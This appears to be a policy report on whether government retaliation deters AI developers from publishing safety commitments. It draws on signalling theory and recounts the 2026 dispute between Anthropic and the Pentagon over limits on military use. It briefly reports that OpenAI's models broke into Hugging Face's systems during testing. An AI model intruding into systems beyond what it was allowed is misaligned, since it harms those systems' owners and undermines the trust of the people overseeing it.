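# Does the risk of political retaliation deter AI developers from making public safety commitments?

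## What developers promise in public, and how a government can punish them

A public safety commitment is an AI developer's published promise to follow a safety practice or limit its conduct in a way that people outside the company can later check. "Developer" here means a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. These companies have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough, publish their test results, and forbid customers certain uses. They made most of these promises before any law required them.

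In early 2026 the US government took measures against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in a dispute over two limits on military use that the company had publicly defended. Other developers saw this, and if a public promise can lead to a government penalty, a cautious company might promise less, word its promises more loosely, or make them only in private.

### Where the promises came from

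On 21 July 2023 President Joe Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight commitments. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They also promised to guard their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run) and to help outsiders report security flaws. To earn public trust, they would mark AI-generated content, report on what their models can and cannot do, study harms such as bias, and build AI for problems like cancer and climate change.

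Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found the wording loose. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, so it excluded GPT-4, OpenAI's top model at the time. The September version set the threshold at each company's own best model instead. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance, and apart from the item on public reporting, the companies had not promised to show the public anything. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence alone, and the average was 53%.

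Sixteen organisations made more demanding commitments on 21 May 2024, when they signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) at a summit in Seoul. They included Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit in France. A safety framework is a developer's standing document on catastrophic risk, which sets out what the developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. Under the Seoul text, a signatory has to say at what point a risk becomes intolerable, how it will keep risks below that point, and what it will do if it fails. In the extreme case, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

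The signatories also promised to be open with the public about all this, but they may withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share those details with "trusted actors", including their home governments. So the commitments have, from the start, allowed for a developer to tell a government what it does not tell the public.

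A few developers already had frameworks by then, including Anthropic, which issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI, which adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Such frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments. In an example from the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), if a model could meaningfully help novices create and use biological or chemical weapons, then the developer adds stronger security, controls on who can use the model, and real-time monitoring. They count twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, but say outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow them, partly because little information is public.

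Governments asked for these promises in 2023 and again in 2024, and heads of government put their names to the announcements. A developer that signed could expect some official goodwill, and any political risk probably lay in not signing. The 2026 dispute reversed this for at least one kind of promise, so the different kinds need to be considered separately.

### Four kinds of statement

**Limits on a developer's own training and release.** Most safety frameworks centre on these limits. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, this duty also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Critical-level duty now applies to Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the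 model was its first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

A limit like this mainly burdens the developer and its investors. An official might still dislike it, for instance because it slows an American company competing with Chinese ones, but the developer is not telling the government how to behave.

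**Usage restrictions on customers** constrain a government when the government is the customer. A usage restriction is a term in a contract or published policy that forbids certain uses of a model. Most developers have some, and most of these, such as a ban on using a chatbot for fraud, don't trouble anyone in power. Anthropic's restrictions led to a dispute with the Pentagon. According to Judge Rita Lin's summary in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, the company held that Claude was not ready for safe use in fully autonomous lethal weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and insisted that the government agree not to use it for either. The Pentagon wanted an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for every lawful purpose with no further limits from the developer. An official may see a developer's refusal of such a term as a private company claiming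 a veto over defence policy, while the company sees it as a statement about what its product can safely do.

**Promises to disclose** bind a developer to publish information, whatever it turns out to be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to publishing Risk Reports, which detail what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what protections are in place, and whether the benefits justify the risks. The company may redact some details, such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. The policy also requires it to publish safety roadmaps, but the company describes the goals in them as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", so readers have to check which statements are binding. The political risk depends on what a developer discloses. A report that a model has become dangerous gives regulators,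 people suing the developer, and politicians of any party something to use against the developer.

**Public advocacy of regulation** is not strictly a commitment, because it binds nobody. It belongs here because a government may resent this kind of speech about safety, and because it is the easiest of the four to give up, since a company can stop without amending any document. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, written after its own models had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, OpenAI urges governments to enact safety and security requirements for developers and for the companies that run their models. It also wants stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. A company that publishes such a paper openly disagrees with an administration that opposes these rules, but comes close to flattering one that favours them.

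### When a penalty counts as retaliation

Political retaliation is a penalty that a government imposes on a company because of what it said or stood for. Two other things are superficially similar and can influence companies in the same way.

If an army wants a model without conditions and a developer will not sell it on those terms, the army can make an ordinary procurement choice and buy from someone else. The developer loses the sale, and its rivals may well drop similar conditions from their own contracts. Any large customer has that power. Judge Lin distinguished this choice from punishment in March 2026, when she temporarily blocked the measures against Anthropic. If the worry was the military chain of command, she wrote, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) "could just stop using Claude". Instead, the measures "appear designed to punish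 Anthropic", a passage quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The closing paragraph of her order, which Techdirt's *Hegseth’s War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) reprints in part, left the department free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers, provided it did so lawfully.

Her order did block a supply chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The designation goes well beyond cancelling a contract, because it bars the supplier from the defence procurement it covers and restricts what other defence contractors may use in their work for the Pentagon.

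The other lookalike is enforcement of a general law. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and it can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own text, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out. That makes a precise promise more expensive to break, and a careful lawyer might well advise a vaguer one. The state is not punishing anyone's opinions, though, and the rule applies to every large developer alike. If frameworks grow vaguer after such a law takes effect, fear of retaliation is only one of the possible reasons. (A general law can still serve as a tool of retaliation if officials enforce it only against a critic. The thing to look at then is how they treated other companies that did the same.)

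The word "because" makes the definition hard to apply, since motives are hard to prove and in Anthropic's case the government gave national security as its reason. The courts have not settled whether the episode as a whole was retaliation. The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use a national security risk.

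Whether a penalty is lawful may matter less for deterrence than it seems. A lawyer at another developer, advising on whether to publish a limit, will want to know what happened to the last company that did. If anything, a penalty upheld in court would frighten other developers more than one struck down.

It is less clear what the lawyer should conclude, because the main punishment of 2026 concerned usage restrictions, not a safety framework. The two disputed terms were conditions on a customer. Anthropic keeps such conditions in its Usage Policy, which is separate from the Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk. A developer could conclude only that it should not tell the military what it may do with a model, and leave its own framework unchanged. Or it could conclude that any conspicuous public stand on safety invites trouble, which would apply to frameworks too.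 The punishment alone is not enough to establish an effect on frameworks, which would need separate evidence.

### Three predictions

If the threat of retaliation deters developers, the effect should be visible in three places in what they published after February 2026.

Developers might make **fewer commitments**, withdrawing existing promises or declining to make new ones they would otherwise have made. A steady or rising number of commitments would be evidence against this, especially at companies with a lot of federal business to lose.

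Counting documents is a poor way to find out, however. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists four new versions of Anthropic's policy between April and July 2026, all after the dispute broke out, but a revision can add promises or remove them. Some frameworks were also missing before the punishment. Stelling and colleagues found only twelve published frameworks to assess in 2025, fewer than the number of companies that had signed at Seoul. And since California now requires large developers to publish a framework, having one is weak evidence that a company is willing to make promises. Voluntary practices are better evidence, and a retreat would show up in them first. OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements, in introducing a separate document that matches its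 practices to the Californian and European rules.

A shift to **vaguer commitments** would be harder to spot, because the wording was already vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as serious as pausing development. Competition was also an obvious cause of some loosening. In April 2025, almost a year before the government moved against Anthropic, OpenAI said it would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one (Fortune, 2025). Its earlier rule had been to release nothing above "medium" risk.

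Vague language in a 2026 framework does not by itself show that the developer feared retaliation. If fear of retaliation is the cause, wording should loosen faster after February 2026, and most in the passages a government customer might object to. Wording that stayed as specific as before, or became more so, would count against this explanation. So would equal loosening at developers with no defence business, which would point to competition or uncertainty about the technology. Loosening after February could also have other causes. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. The announcement came after the Hugging Face break-in. If the new version is softer, the thresholds and the break-in are the first explanations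 to rule out.

Finally, developers might make **more private commitments**. They would keep a promise but move it out of public view, into an unpublished contract clause or a briefing for officials. The Seoul exception already offers a respectable way to do this. If developers keep publishing their contract terms with the government, or risk reports as detailed as before, that would count against the prediction. So would a promise that disappears from both the contracts and the website, since the company would have dropped it rather than hidden it.

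This is the hardest of the three to test, because a private promise that stays private looks the same from outside as no promise at all. Wang and colleagues had a similar problem when scoring companies on the 2023 commitments. A company could have kept its word and still scored zero because it had published no proof, and in some cases it may not have been allowed to disclose what it had shared with a government. Any evidence will come mostly from leaks, court filings and the occasional published contract.

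## How a threat of punishment changes what a public promise reveals

Suppose two AI developers publish the same promise to hold back any model that fails a test for dangerous abilities. One already runs the test and has delayed a release because of it, while the other hopes it never has to keep its promise. A customer or regulator can't tell from the promise which company to trust. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly in job applicants and hostile states. Their central idea is that people believe a statement when an insincere speaker would have had too much to lose by making it. If that is right, a government that threatens to punish safety promises might, up to a point, make them more believable.

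### Why a believable promise has to cost something

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) considers an employer who can see an applicant's schooling but cannot tell in advance how productive the applicant will be. In Spence's example, some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. A unit of schooling costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group half as much, counting time and effort as well as money. Schooling does not change anyone's productivity. The employer guesses that everyone above a certain level of schooling is worth 2, and pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

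If the bar is 1.5 units, a less productive applicant who clears it earns 2, spends 1.5 and keeps 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without schooling. A more productive applicant keeps 1.25, and so goes to school. The employer's guess is therefore right, and Spence calls such a belief self-confirming. Any bar between 1 and 2 has the same effect. If the bar is 0.5 everybody clears it, and if it is 2.5 nobody tries, so in either case the employer can't use schooling to tell applicants apart.

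The employer can tell the two groups apart only because schooling is a greater burden for one than for the other. If the burden were equal, Spence points out, everyone would make the same choice. A costly signal is an action that reveals what an actor is like because actors of another kind would find it too burdensome.

For AI developers, the difference is mainly in how much they give up by keeping a promise. A company that employs a testing team and would have delayed a risky release anyway gives up little by promising to delay it, while a company that intends to release on schedule gives up a lot.

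Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, applied the idea to international relations, where a government wants to convince another that it will fight, but would say the same thing if it were bluffing. Fearon distinguished two ways to be convincing. A government can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilising troops, or it can tie its hands by making a public statement that its own citizens will hold against it if it backs down. An AI company sinks costs when it builds a testing laboratory. Publishing a safety framework mostly ties the company's hands, because posting it takes almost no money and the company is penalised only later, if it breaks its word and people notice.

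*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, was an early application of costly signaling theory to AI. It uses the same four kinds of cost that Quek distinguishes in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). Two come from Fearon, and Quek adds installment costs, which a sender commits to incurring later whatever happens, and reducible costs, which a sender incurs now but can recover by keeping its word. CSET counts public commitments to test AI models as tying hands, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. One of its examples of an installment cost is Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product.

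CSET defines a costly signal by what the sender would lose by backing down. Under a government threat, a developer also risks punishment for making a promise or refusing to drop it. A developer in Anthropic's position in 2026 may therefore lose customers if it abandons a limit, and officials may punish it if it doesn't.

### A small model

Four quantities are enough to see how a threat changes the choice. B is the benefit of the trust that a public promise earns from customers, recruits and regulators. The cost of keeping the promise is c. The chance that the government punishes the company for the promise is p, and L is what the company loses if that happens. The developer promises publicly if

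B − c − pL > 0

Suppose B is 10 and L is 20. These numbers are illustrative, though the supply chain risk designation of 2026 shows that L can be large for a company with defence business. Keeping the promise reduces a committed developer's payoff by 3 and an uncommitted developer's by 8. For now, suppose either company would keep any promise it made.

A developer can also promise privately, for instance in an unpublished assurance to a regulator. Fewer people hear a private promise, so let it earn only 5, and let it carry a tenth of the risk of punishment. Each developer's net gain is then:

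| Chance of punishment (p) | Committed, public promise | Uncommitted, public promise | Committed, private promise | Uncommitted, private promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 2 | −3 |
| 0.2 | 3 | −2 | 1.6 | −3.4 |
| 0.5 | −3 | −8 | 1 | −4 |

Without a threat of punishment, both developers promise in public, so observers learn nothing about either from the promise. The White House commitments of 2023 were close to this case because the government had asked for them, so a signature did not show which companies would follow through.

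At p = 0.2, the expected loss from punishment is 4. The committed developer still gains 3 by making the promise, while the uncommitted one would lose 2 and so stays quiet. A promise therefore shows that the developer is committed. The threat is the same for both, and it separates them only because it pushes the uncommitted developer's total losses above its gain from promising. If both developers lost the same amount by keeping the promise, they would stop promising at the same level of threat.

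At p = 0.5 the expected loss is 10 and neither developer promises in public. An observer can't tell the two apart by their silence, just as they couldn't when there was no threat and both developers promised.

A developer stops making the promise when p reaches (B − c)/L, which is 0.10 for the uncommitted developer and 0.35 for the committed one. Between those values only the committed developer promises, so the promise is informative. The width of this range is the difference between the two developers' costs divided by L, so a harsher penalty narrows it. If L doubles to 40, the range runs from 0.05 to 0.175. When the penalty is large enough to ruin a company, even a fairly small chance of retaliation deters committed developers too.

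The private option narrows the band further. At p = 0.2 the committed developer gains 3 from a public promise and 1.6 from a private one, so it promises publicly. At p = 0.5 it promises privately and gains 1. It switches at about p = 0.28. Just above that point, a public promise would still bring a gain, but a smaller one than a private promise. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager, 2024) cites work by Shuhei Kurizaki showing that states make threats in private to avoid rousing the public in the state they are threatening. An official who hears of a developer's limit in private can likewise accept it without appearing to have given way. Whoever receives the private promise learns that the developer is committed, because an uncommitted developer would lose by making it. Nobody else can tell the two developers apart, since neither has promised anything in public.

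### Does a threat really make speech more credible?

Research on other subjects has found the pattern in the middle row of the table. Washington Monthly's *Repression and Mass Protests in Non-Democratic Regimes* (2011) describes a paper by Ruth Kricheli, Yair Livne and Beatriz Magaloni on regimes that use violence against protesters. Protests are rarer under such regimes, but those that happen are more likely to bring the regime down, because people who march despite the danger show others how deep the discontent is.

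Companies that take sides in political disputes are a closer comparison. In *Cashing in on the culture wars?*, Melloni, Patacconi and Vikander (2023) model chief executives who can claim liberal or conservative values at no direct cost, to customers who know the claims may be false. Where selling to everyone is very profitable, all the executives keep quiet. Where one view dominates, as with "sustainability", they all profess it and customers ignore the claim. Claims become believable only on subjects where a good number of customers will be angry enough to shop elsewhere. The paper contrasts Nike's 2018 advertisement with Colin Kaepernick, the American football player who had knelt during the national anthem, with a 2017 Pepsi advertisement that tried to please both protesters and police and came across as fake. The two campaigns illustrate the mechanism well, but they don't prove much because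 they were picked after the fact.

Investors also seem to read risky stances this way. *The Informational Value of CEO Activism* (2026) argues that such stances help financial analysts refine their earnings forecasts. One example it gives is Netflix's Ted Sarandos, who said in 2019 that the company would reconsider filming in Georgia if restrictive abortion laws took effect. In purely theoretical work, Kartik's *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (2005) builds on research by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks, who studied how a speaker who can destroy some of their own money may be able to communicate more than one who can only talk.

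In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs added little credibility when they were low and a lot when they were high. If people judge developers the same way, a mild threat may deter some insincere promises without making observers trust the remaining ones more. To increase trust, the threat would have to be severe enough to convince observers but mild enough that committed developers still make promises, and such a level may not exist.

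Promises can become more informative without conduct becoming safer. With no threat, both developers in the model make the promise and, by assumption, keep it. At p = 0.2 only one does, so the public knows more about which company is careful but has one fewer company bound to be careful. The committed developer also takes an expected loss of 4 to be believed. Spence noticed a similar waste in the job market. Once schooling separates the two groups of applicants, requiring more of it adds to the productive applicants' burden without giving the employer new information. An outside auditor could separate the two developers without the penalty, so the result is hardly an argument for threatening developers.

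### Why two audiences make for vague wording

In the model, a developer either makes a promise or doesn't. In practice it can also choose the wording, and the theory of cheap talk is more useful for understanding that choice. Cheap talk is speech that carries no direct penalty and that nobody can verify. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who knows something a listener needs to know but wants a somewhat different outcome. The speaker ends up reporting only a range that contains the truth, because the listener would not believe an exact figure that the speaker had a reason to shade. For the same reason, a developer that has privately settled on a precise danger threshold might publish only that it will stop at "unacceptable" risk.

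But a published promise has more than one audience. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models a speaker who addresses two listeners at once, and the model fits a usage restriction rather well. Suppose a developer is either firm, meaning it would refuse a government demand to drop the restriction, or flexible, meaning it would give way. Customers want a firm developer and defence officials want a flexible one. Any developer would claim to be firm when talking only to customers and flexible when talking only to officials, so neither audience has much reason to believe what it hears in private.

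Customers and officials both hear a public promise, so a lie that helps a developer with one audience hurts it with the other. Suppose a firm developer gains 6 if customers recognize it as firm but loses 4 if officials do, while a flexible developer gains 5 if officials recognize it as flexible but loses 3 if customers do. These figures are relative to what the developer gets if that audience mistakes it for the other kind. Each developer then nets 2 by telling the truth in public, and would net 0 by fooling both audiences. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It breaks down if officials start to punish firmness and the firm developer's loss rises from 4 to 10, because honesty then leaves it 4 worse off than posing as flexible. Every developer then says the same thing, and neither audience can tell which kind it is.

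Even when honest speech is possible, a developer may prefer to avoid it. If customers trust the company and officials buy from it unless they hear otherwise, a vague statement gets a firm developer the 6 from its customers without losing the 4. It gets a flexible developer the 5 from officials without losing the 3. Both do better than the 2 that honesty would bring. Farrell and Gibbons's example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay as long as there is some hope of getting it. The boss keeps both by remaining "inscrutable". A phrase like "appropriate limits on military use" would let a developer keep both customers and officials, since each group can read into it what they like.

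A vague safety promise works only while both customers and officials give the company the benefit of the doubt. If customers begin to treat vague wording as a bad sign, it will no longer reassure them. Officials can also insist on a plain answer. The Pentagon did so with its any-lawful-use term, which leaves a developer little room to sign and keep an unstated limit.

Farrell and Gibbons also mention that when there are more than two possible truths, a speaker could be clear about some things and vague about others. Developers could then be expected to write clearly about biological weapons, where customers and officials want much the same thing, and vaguely about surveillance or autonomous weapons. A framework that became equally vague about everything would fit the two-audience explanation less well.

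What a public promise reveals also depends on the relative strength of its audiences. *Strategic Symbolic Politics* (Foster, 2020) describes how Bill Clinton publicly criticised the recording artist Sister Souljah at a 1992 conference of Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition. Centrists could take his remarks seriously because they infuriated Jackson. "To show that you are aligned with someone, you must alienate someone else," Foster writes. But when one audience is much stronger than the other, everyone claims to be on its side, and the claim becomes uninformative even to the strong audience. A government that frightened every developer into professing cooperation would not know which of them meant it. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) examines an older form of this problem, Ronald Wintrobe's argument that repression makes autocrats less secure because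 it hides discontent from them.

Some evidence suggests that people do change what they say in this way. In *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, Battaglini and Makarov had volunteers play such games in a laboratory and found that adding another audience changed what the sender told the original one. Tom Lyon, who studies how companies overstate or understate their environmental record, said in University of Michigan News' *Brownwashing* that "companies communicate based on who's watching them most closely".

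### Where the assumptions give way

The model's most fragile assumption is that an uncommitted developer must lose 8 if it makes the promise. It loses 8 only if it keeps the promise, and if nobody can check, it may do better to promise and then break its word. Suppose its expected loss from getting caught is 1. The uncommitted developer then gains from a public promise until p reaches 0.45, while the committed developer still stops promising publicly at 0.35. Between those values, only the developer that doesn't intend to keep the promise makes it. A threat therefore makes public promises more informative only where outsiders can find out who broke them. The same applies to private promises, which are usually harder to check.

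A company might also escape punishment by withdrawing its promise when officials object. An uncommitted developer could then benefit from the promise until the first warning and drop it. Publishing the promise would therefore reveal little about a developer's commitment compared with standing by it after a warning. In models where a signal either uses up resources upfront or makes it harder to back down, but not both, such as Fearon's, leaders never bluff. Real signals often combine these effects, and bluffing is then possible. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, found this for military mobilisation, which has both effects.

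The committed developer may also be the first to stop making promises. The model gives both companies the same B, but a company with a good reputation gains less from one more promise. If B is only 4 for the committed developer, it stops promising at p = 0.05, before the uncommitted one does. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) reaches a comparable result for environmental claims. In that paper, activists punish companies that publicise good news and hide bad news. More pressure from these activists leads companies with poor expected performance to disclose more, and deters companies with good expected performance from disclosing at all. Investors already expect good news from the better companies, so announcing it gains them little and exposes them to punishment. This makes the hopeful reading of the middle row harder to defend.

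No developer knows p, the probability of retaliation. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, partly relaxed the order two weeks later, and then lifted it, all in less than three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The stated concern was security, so the order was not clearly retaliation, but it would have done little to help a company predict the government's next move. Uncertainty also makes promises harder to interpret, because outsiders don't know a developer's estimate of p. A developer that puts p at 0.05 will promise in public whether or not it is committed, while one that puts it at 0.2 will do so only if it is committed.

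The value of p also varies by company. A government that punishes one developer as an example wants the others to raise their estimates of p, and Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warned that the precedents could reach well beyond Anthropic. But a company on good terms with officials may reasonably conclude that the example doesn't apply to it. Another may have no federal contracts to lose, so its L is small. Either could make the same promise as Anthropic at much less risk, and the promise would be weaker evidence of its commitment.

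**Rewards for defiance.** So far B has stayed fixed, but the trust a promise earns should depend on who else is making it. Suppose half of all developers are committed, and a promise is worth 20 times the share of promisers who are committed. If everyone promises, it is worth 10, as before. At p = 0.5, promising costs an uncommitted developer a total of 18, so it will join in only while at least 90% of promisers are committed. The committed developers then net 5 each, so they now promise under the same threat that silenced both companies in the table, and nearly all the promises are sincere.

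However, companies may all stay silent if customers think a company that promises alone is no more reliable than average. Its promise would then be worth only 10, so no company would make one, and nothing would correct the customers' view. This is again one of Spence's self-confirming beliefs. The outcome depends on what customers infer about the first company to make a promise. Public sympathy after a punishment would also encourage promises, since a company that wins back half its losses in new business effectively faces an L of 10. But if sympathy brought in more than the penalty took away, uncommitted companies would want to be punished too, and defiance would no longer reveal much about a company's commitment.

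**Gains for rivals.** The table puts the value of silence at zero, but when a government punishes one supplier, others can take its customers. After the move against Anthropic, several defence contractors began shifting to other AI providers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Suppose a silent developer gains 5 whenever the government punishes a rival that spoke up. The committed developer now falls silent at p = 0.28 instead of 0.35, and the uncommitted one at 0.08 instead of 0.10. Competition can also raise c, because a developer loses more by holding back a model when others are about to release theirs. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave this reason for loosening the company's policy shortly before the Pentagon's designation. He said it made little sense to make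 "unilateral commitments if competitors are blazing ahead".

Developers could reduce the threat of punishment by promising together. Nobody can profit from a rival's punishment if every rival has made the same promise, and officials may hesitate to punish all their suppliers at once. But a joint promise lowers p, the probability of punishment, and once p falls below 0.10 the uncommitted developers will sign as well, so signing no longer shows which developers are committed.

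## What the US government punished in its dispute with Anthropic

Keeping a limit private makes a developer safer only if officials object to the publicity. If they object to the limit itself, they will punish a private one too, because they will almost certainly notice it in a contract they have to sign. The two courts that ruled on the Anthropic dispute disagreed about which of these the government objected to. The judge in San Francisco found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, while the appeals court in Washington found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term.

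### From a contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin recounted the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agreed on most of it. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

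Throughout this period, the usage policy for Pentagon work prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In other respects it was looser than the commercial policy, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the prohibitions.

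In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

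On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on AI strategy, with a subsection promising "Hard-Nosed Realism" in place of "Utopian Idealism". The memorandum required every department contract for AI services to include a term allowing any lawful use. Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a rule that covered all suppliers, which made it harder for the Pentagon to make a concession quietly.

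Meanwhile, the argument had become public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI-powered surveillance and autonomous weapons, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with the *New York Times*. The press quoted Hegseth as saying the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Unnamed people familiar with the talks described each side's position to reporters.

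Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February, the day Anthropic also issued a revised safety framework. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described the meeting in a declaration that the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised them. He did not suggest that Claude was insecure. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Or he might take Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Lin later remarked that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and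 the second treated it as essential to national security.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he said that some uses went beyond what the technology could safely do, and that the company could not "in good conscience" agree to them.

### The penalties

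At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Donald Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

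Federal agencies began dropping Anthropic the same day. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Veterans Affairs followed the next week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The regulator that oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also ended its dealings with Anthropic.

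The formal justification came after the announcements. On 2 March Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memorandum on the risk the company posed. Hegseth signed the designation the next day under two laws. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) lists a formal determination dated 3 March that it did not receive until 19 March. One of the laws, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the Defense Department's national security systems. The other, section 4713 of title 41, covers information technology more broadly. It is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls rarely used. Challenges under section 4713 go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), which is why there are two lawsuits.

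On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### What Anthropic stood to lose

The $200 million agreement was a small part of the possible loss. Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Over one hundred enterprise customers contacted the company, worried about the consequences of staying associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which is unrelated to warfare.

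Anthropic made the forecast to persuade a judge to intervene, so it had reason to choose a high number, but the government did not rebut it and Lin accepted it. She blocked the measures on 26 March, 27 days after the two posts, so nobody found out what a full year of them would have cost. The government later pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had risen since, and that agencies had not yet terminated its contracts. Lin replied that this reflected her injunction.

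The D.C. Circuit was less willing to intervene, and on 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict.

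How much another developer could lose therefore depends heavily on the courts. Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once and got an injunction within a month, but a smaller company might lose most of its customers before its first hearing.

### The government's case

Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk grew during the negotiations, first when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when, by his account, the company demanded an approval role in operations. He wrote that Anthropic then used the talks for publicity and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and that its leadership finally questioned the use of Claude during a military operation.

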